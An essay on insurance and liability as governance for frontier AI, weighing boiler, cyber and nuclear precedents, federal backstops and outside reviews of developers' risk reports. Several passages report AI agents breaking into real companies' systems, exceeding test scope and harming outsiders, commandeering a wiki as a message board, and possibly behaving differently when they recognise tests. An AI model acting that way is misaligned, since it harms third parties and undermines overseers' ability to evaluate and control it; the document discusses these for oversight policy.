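Insurers are introducing new AI policies, mostly for companies that use AI or sell products built on it. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. HSB, the old boiler insurer, now a Munich Re company, sells AI liability insurance to small businesses. Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC insures only companies that are certified against a standard called AIUC-1, with outside evaluations every quarter, which is fairly close to how HSB combined inspection with insurance.

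Lack of demand is unlikely to hold back insurance for AI risks. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers and found that more than 90 percent wanted such cover and more than two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it.

Developers need far larger policies than these. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, a fifth of the copyright settlement that Anthropic is paying from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered using captive insurers, which Trout would forbid.

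Developers limit their liability by contract as well. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that spent $100,000 in that period and then lost a $5 million discrimination case over the model's decisions could recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI. Copyright claims are an exception, since the main developers agree to protect customers against them. The cap gives developers less reason to prevent other kinds of harm, and a small business does not restore that incentive by buying its own insurance.

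Trout and colleagues treat insuring AI agents and insuring against catastrophes as separate problems. They think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for agents by 2030 if insurers pool incident data and agree on standards. They expect disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of control over AI to require other arrangements, including a mutual insurer for developers, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if the disaster happens. The 37 authors include four from AIUC and others from the insurance broker Aon, the insurer QBE, Anthropic and OpenAI. Several of their employers would sell these products or need the cover.

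### The proposed federal backstop

CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made commercial nuclear power insurable. After an accident, the operator's own insurance pays first, all the operators then contribute to a second layer, and the government backs both layers.

Trout and colleagues have sketched a scheme for AI with a first layer of about $500 million in private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool were $20 billion and a disaster caused $100 billion of insured damage, private insurance and the industry would pay $20.5 billion. The government would have to pay the other $79.5 billion, unless the law capped the total.

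Before the backstop is created, CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents, so that Congress can estimate the losses, and a precise legal definition of an AI catastrophe. An unclear definition can lead to long disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

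CSIS also says that the backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe ever triggered it. The government would make no payments in that case, but the guarantee might still affect how developers behave. A developer that expects the government to absorb the worst losses has less reason to prevent them, which is moral hazard again. The industry pool would reduce the problem, because every developer would pay for a disaster before taxpayers did. Congress could also make regular inspection a condition of the guarantee.

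### Steam as a precedent

CSIS mentions steam only once, when it claims that insurance has sped up every transformative technology since steam while serving as one of the country's most effective safety regulators. The report gives no figures for boilers, and its account of cyber insurance is hard to reconcile with that claim. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. CSIS largely accepts these findings and uses them to argue that AI insurers need better data and independent verification from the start.

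These proposals discuss electricity, fire and nuclear power more than boilers. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. CSIS cites the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896. Insurers helped to produce its model codes, and states and cities made them law, much as states did with the engineers' boiler code.

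Trout tries to work out the conditions under which insurers reduce harm. Trout says that both sides of the debate over whether insurance would make frontier AI safer, Trout included, had been content to pile up examples. Examples cannot settle the question, because critics can answer a list of successes with a list of failures.

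## How far the boiler evidence applies to frontier AI

Insurance creates moral hazard, but it also gives the insurer a reason to make its customers more careful. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's pricing, inspections and refusals outweigh the moral hazard, so that there is less harm than there would be without insurance.

Trout's test for this has two steps. The first is to ask whether companies were taking too little care before they bought insurance. If they were already careful enough, an insurer can at most undo the moral hazard its own policy created. The second is to ask whether insurers can and will correct the problem, which depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how strongly insurers compete.

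British factory boilers pass the first step easily, because until 1880 owners seldom had to pay for workers killed in an explosion. They only partly pass the second. Insurers found and reported dangerous boilers, but they often sold policies too small to justify much inspection, and an owner they refused could keep operating without insurance.

Frontier developers also seem to pass the first step. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) points to developers' shared reputation as well as the race for market share. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl hurt the whole nuclear industry, and one developer's disaster could do the same to AI, but each developer would rather have the others pay to prevent it. There may also be a winner's curse, in which the company most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger. Finally,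 a developer may be judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages it owed.

### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer has assets of 50 and a 1 percent chance each year of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 a year. A precaution costing 2 a year would halve the chance and save society 5 a year in expected harm.

The developer can't lose more than its assets. It expects to lose 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 a year, without the precaution and 0.25 a year with it. The precaution would cost 2 and save the developer only 0.25, so the developer doesn't take it.

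Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure the full 1,000, and the insurer prices the risk accurately. Ignoring the insurer's overheads, the premium is 10 without the precaution and 5 with it, so the developer saves 5 in premiums by spending 2 on the precaution.

A policy with a limit of 50 would not have this effect. After a disaster, the insurer would pay 50, the developer would lose its own 50, and the victims would bear the other 900 in losses. The precaution would reduce the premium by 0.25 and the developer's own expected loss by 0.25, so the total saving would still be far less than the precaution's cost.

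| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.50 | 2.25 | No precaution |
| Cover of 50, accurately priced | 1.00 | 2.50 | No precaution |
| Full cover, accurately priced | 10.00 | 7.00 | Precaution |
| Full cover, same premium either way | 10.00 | 12.00 | No precaution |

The precaution is worthwhile only if the insurer and the developer together stand to lose more than 400. The developer therefore needs a policy of more than 350 on top of its own assets.

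The developer would not buy full cover by choice, because going without costs it only 0.5 a year. That is the main argument for making insurance compulsory. But a mandate would not be enough if the premium were the same whatever the developer did. The developer would then save nothing by taking the precaution, which is worse than having no insurance. The insurer has to check whether the precaution is in place and either set the premium accordingly or refuse to cover a developer that lacks it.

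The insurer also has to be able to pay. An insurer with only 200 in capital and no backing from others could lose at most 200. The precaution would then save it just 1 a year, so the insurer would have too little reason to insist on it.

Real insurance policies are small compared with the possible losses. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, according to Trout. With OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million, its insurers would pay only 3 percent of a loss that size. OpenAI has other assets to lose, so its position is less extreme than the one in the example.

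### What happened with cyber insurance

In a 2022 article, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued against relying on insurers. Trout cites it for examples of insurers that failed to control moral hazard, underpriced risks to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information.

Insurers may have good commercial reasons to do little about safety. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals. A customer can take an insurer's advice and then buy a cheaper policy elsewhere, and strict rules may drive customers away.

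Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raised similar doubts about AI in 2025, using cyber insurance as their precedent. They argued that liability insurers "are unlikely to price coverage for AI safety risks" in a way that makes companies safer. Cyber insurers long relied on yearly questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. After an attack, some insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings might be used as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit. This made it harder for the customer to prevent the next attack.

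Trout replies that cyber insurers have started to improve. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also thinks critics make too much of the lack of past insurance claims for AI, since insurers can test a live AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear plant.

Trout also replies that even crude pricing would help. Premiums based only on a developer's size and how widely it deployed its models would still rise as it did more, which would discourage excessive activity. But in the last row of the table, where the premium is a flat 10, a developer that expected to earn 8 from a model would not release it, while one that expected to earn 50 would release it and skip the precaution. Leading developers expect very large revenues, so crude pricing might do little to make them more careful.

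Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers price the risk well overall. But insurers can profit without preventing attacks, as long as premiums exceed claims and costs. CSIS says the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed independent checks on customers' security.

Insurance could also crowd out regulation, because legislators might think the problem solved or insurers might lobby to protect their business. Trout does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation, but expects insurers of catastrophic risks to lobby for stricter rules, which would reduce the claims they pay, and to produce knowledge that helps officials write those rules.

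British boiler insurers wanted stricter liability, which helped them sell policies, but they opposed compulsory government inspection, which threatened to replace them. In the United States, states commissioned insurers' employees to inspect boilers, and regulation and private inspection grew together. AI insurers may likewise support rules that bring them customers and oppose those that give their work to officials.

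### Frequent explosions and rare disasters

An insurer covering 20,000 British boilers could expect about four explosions a year at the insured rate of 2 per 10,000. Within a decade, it could have used about forty cases to learn which boilers were dangerous.

AI catastrophes would provide no such record. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 61 percent, and a new precaution that halved each developer's risk would raise it to 78 percent. Ten quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the precaution worked.

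AI failures are also less independent than boiler explosions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. A single supplier's mistake could similarly cause losses at several developers.

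CSIS makes a similar point using the Berliner framework, nine criteria that insurers have used for more than 40 years to judge whether they can cover a new risk. Generative AI fails three outright: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer can find out about its customers.

This difference favours public regulators for catastrophes, because they can act before anyone suffers a loss. For smaller, more frequent losses, such as those from chatbots that give customers false information, the boiler insurers are a much better model.

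Trout draws nearly the opposite conclusion about catastrophes, arguing that an insurer with a great deal to lose and no useful claims history has to study how a disaster could happen and watch its customers closely. That is plausible if the policy is large and the insurer can pay. But it might take decades to find out whether the insurer's analysis was right, and a bad analysis would look as successful as a good one until the first disaster.

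### Testing a boiler and testing a model

Boiler inspections missed hidden cracks, but engineers broadly agreed on what strength meant and how to measure it.

AI evaluators have no equivalent. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will resist human control or take over. Companies report results on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. A boiler's strength does not change during an inspection, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

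The hydrostatic test was also safe, but tests of an AI model's hacking ability can harm outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

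Weak tests are a problem for private and public oversight alike, since a government inspector would have no better test than an insurer's engineer. They are a reason to doubt any scheme that treats a certificate as proof of safety, and Ohio's proposed protection from lawsuits comes close to doing so. They also strengthen the case for publicly funded research. The Treasury, rather than steamboat owners, paid for the Franklin Institute's experiments on explosions. Cotra argues that AI oversight currently needs more and better evidence about the risk before it needs people to verify companies' claims.

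Still, an inspector can check some important things without new science. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's main safeguards. The company had filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 it did not run them on contractors' chats. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August risk report. An outside inspector with access to the right records could have found it sooner, much as HSB's men found overloaded safety valves in 1869. The boiler evidence probably applies best to this kind of check.

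### What METR could establish at Anthropic

Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outside assessor can now do.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed in the end because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not automate such research.

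METR's review of the August report dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

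Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than outsiders would have assumed.

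An engineer might similarly pass a doubtful boiler because its owner ran it at low pressure. The judgement could be correct, but it would stop being useful once the owner raised the pressure. As models become more capable, the main reason for METR's agreement will weaken.

METR had much more access for its next study. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that between August and October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

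The public could not properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

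These reviews were valuable because they caught mistakes and challenged the company's judgement. None of them could certify that a model was safe, and METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using one.

Access has since improved. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic granted this access voluntarily. An insurer could demand the same access before issuing a policy, but only a law could require it of a developer that chose to go uninsured.

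### Few developers, many boilers

Britain had roughly 100,000 boilers, and opponents of government inspection objected to the cost. That argument is much weaker for frontier AI because there are so few developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) in a single month. A team of six at each would mean 24 people. Congress hired 50 locomotive inspectors in 1911, when the United States probably had about 60,000 locomotives.

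Having few customers also makes it harder for an insurer to be strict. HSB lost little if it turned away one factory among thousands, but an insurer with four customers paying equal premiums would lose a quarter of its premiums by refusing one.

Trout prefers a mutual insurer. According to Trout, no single member controls a mutual's board, and even sceptics accept that mutuals often reduce harm. But members of a very small mutual might share an interest in lenient rules. On balance, the small number of developers is a reason to prefer public inspection, or at least a public body that can overrule the insurer.

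The businesses that use AI, by contrast, are far more numerous than boilers ever were. Government could not inspect them all, so private insurers and auditors would probably have to carry out most inspections, as they did in British factories.

### Harm to strangers

A boiler explosion usually wrecked the owner's property. That gave even a selfish owner some reason to prevent it, though his workers often suffered most.

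An AI developer may lose much less of its own property than a boiler owner. In the most prominent recent loss-of-control incident, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. Apart from damage to its reputation, a developer bears the cost of such an incident only if the law makes it pay.

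Private assurance therefore depends on public law here. An insurer that covers liability has little reason to prevent harm for which nobody can successfully sue. Boiler insurers had more to lose, and so more reason to inspect, after legislators required employers to compensate injured workers.

Trout cites the effect of American workers' compensation laws, most of which date from the 1910s. After these laws passed, insurers' engineers worked to make factories safer, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. This fits the boiler history but is weak evidence by itself, because machines and jobs also changed a lot over those years.

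Trout proposes strict liability for AI catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was at fault. Liability would fall on the developer alone, and the law would cap the total. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them much more careful.

A cap need not weaken the incentive to take a cheap precaution. In the earlier example, the precaution would still be worthwhile under any cap above 400. If the precaution cost 4 instead of 2, the cap would have to be above 800. A cap is therefore most likely to discourage expensive precautions, which could include delaying a model.

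### How fast the technology changes

Boilers stayed in use for decades and usually corroded over years. An inspector could apply what he learned from one explosion to similar boilers for the rest of his career.

AI models go out of date much faster than boilers. By the time an insurer has settled the claims from one model, its customers may be using another with different faults. Brinsa adds that a developer's staff may already be working with an unreleased model, so an inspector who waits for the release could be too late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

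Fast technological change is the best argument for letting private bodies write the technical rules. The engineers who wrote the boiler code could revise it without waiting for new legislation.

The boiler evidence is a weaker argument for private enforcement. A developer that has been refused a certificate may be only months from finishing a more capable model, and competition gives it a strong reason to continue. Someone needs the power to make the developer wait while the assessors catch up.

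### The nuclear insurance pools

Nuclear power is a closer precedent for catastrophic AI losses than boilers are, because its serious accidents are rare, can cost more than the operator owns and mostly harm outsiders. American reactors have two main insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, covers liability to the public. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, covers other risks.

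The pool and the mutual are both linked to regular inspection. The pool's engineers visit plants and share their recommendations with the operators. Members of the mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. Trout reports that the institute once brought about the dismissal of a company's two most senior executives by showing the company's board and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warnings the company had not heeded.

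The insurers also seem to have estimated the risk well with very little data. Trout says that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once every 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year). The latest government report at the time put it at once every 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. Trout says only the insurers' figure proved to be within the right order of magnitude.

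The comparison is fair only if both estimates counted the same kind of incident. If they did, the insurers' advantage mattered a great deal. In the example of the judgment-proof developer, an insurer that underestimated the risk by a factor of 50 would reduce the premium by only 0.1 in return for the precaution.

Trout gives insurers part of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. Their share is hard to estimate because the federal regulator oversaw the same plants and there was no group of uninsured reactors for comparison. Even British boilers offer better evidence of how much insurers contributed. The nuclear record supports using insurers alongside a strong regulator, but it provides little evidence of how they would do without one.

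### Inquiries and disclosure

Britain's 1882 act put the causes of boiler explosions on public record. California and Illinois require reports of serious AI incidents, but much of what the public knows still comes from the companies.

Companies don't always disclose incidents quickly. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it.

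A developer may also fail to notice an incident, whereas a boiler explosion is hard to miss. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did. The search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth break-in, from January, only after it began gathering records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

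A duty to report would not have revealed the January incident any sooner, because Anthropic did not know about it. The law would also have to require developers to keep their records and search them. In 1911, Congress similarly required railways to preserve the broken parts after a locomotive accident.

Investigators would also need legal powers like those the Board of Trade's courts had. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, the company could decline individual requests.

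Disclosure may not prevent many accidents by itself, since British boiler explosions stayed at about the same level in the first years after the 1882 act. But it would help insurers as well as regulators. Insurers can't set prices without knowing how often losses happen and how large they are, so CSIS proposes an incident database run by NIST, the federal standards agency. It would be modeled on the database to which airline crews report safety problems. Trout says that laws on reporting data breaches have improved cyber insurance, because insurers and their customers were less able to hide incidents and so put more effort into limiting the harm.
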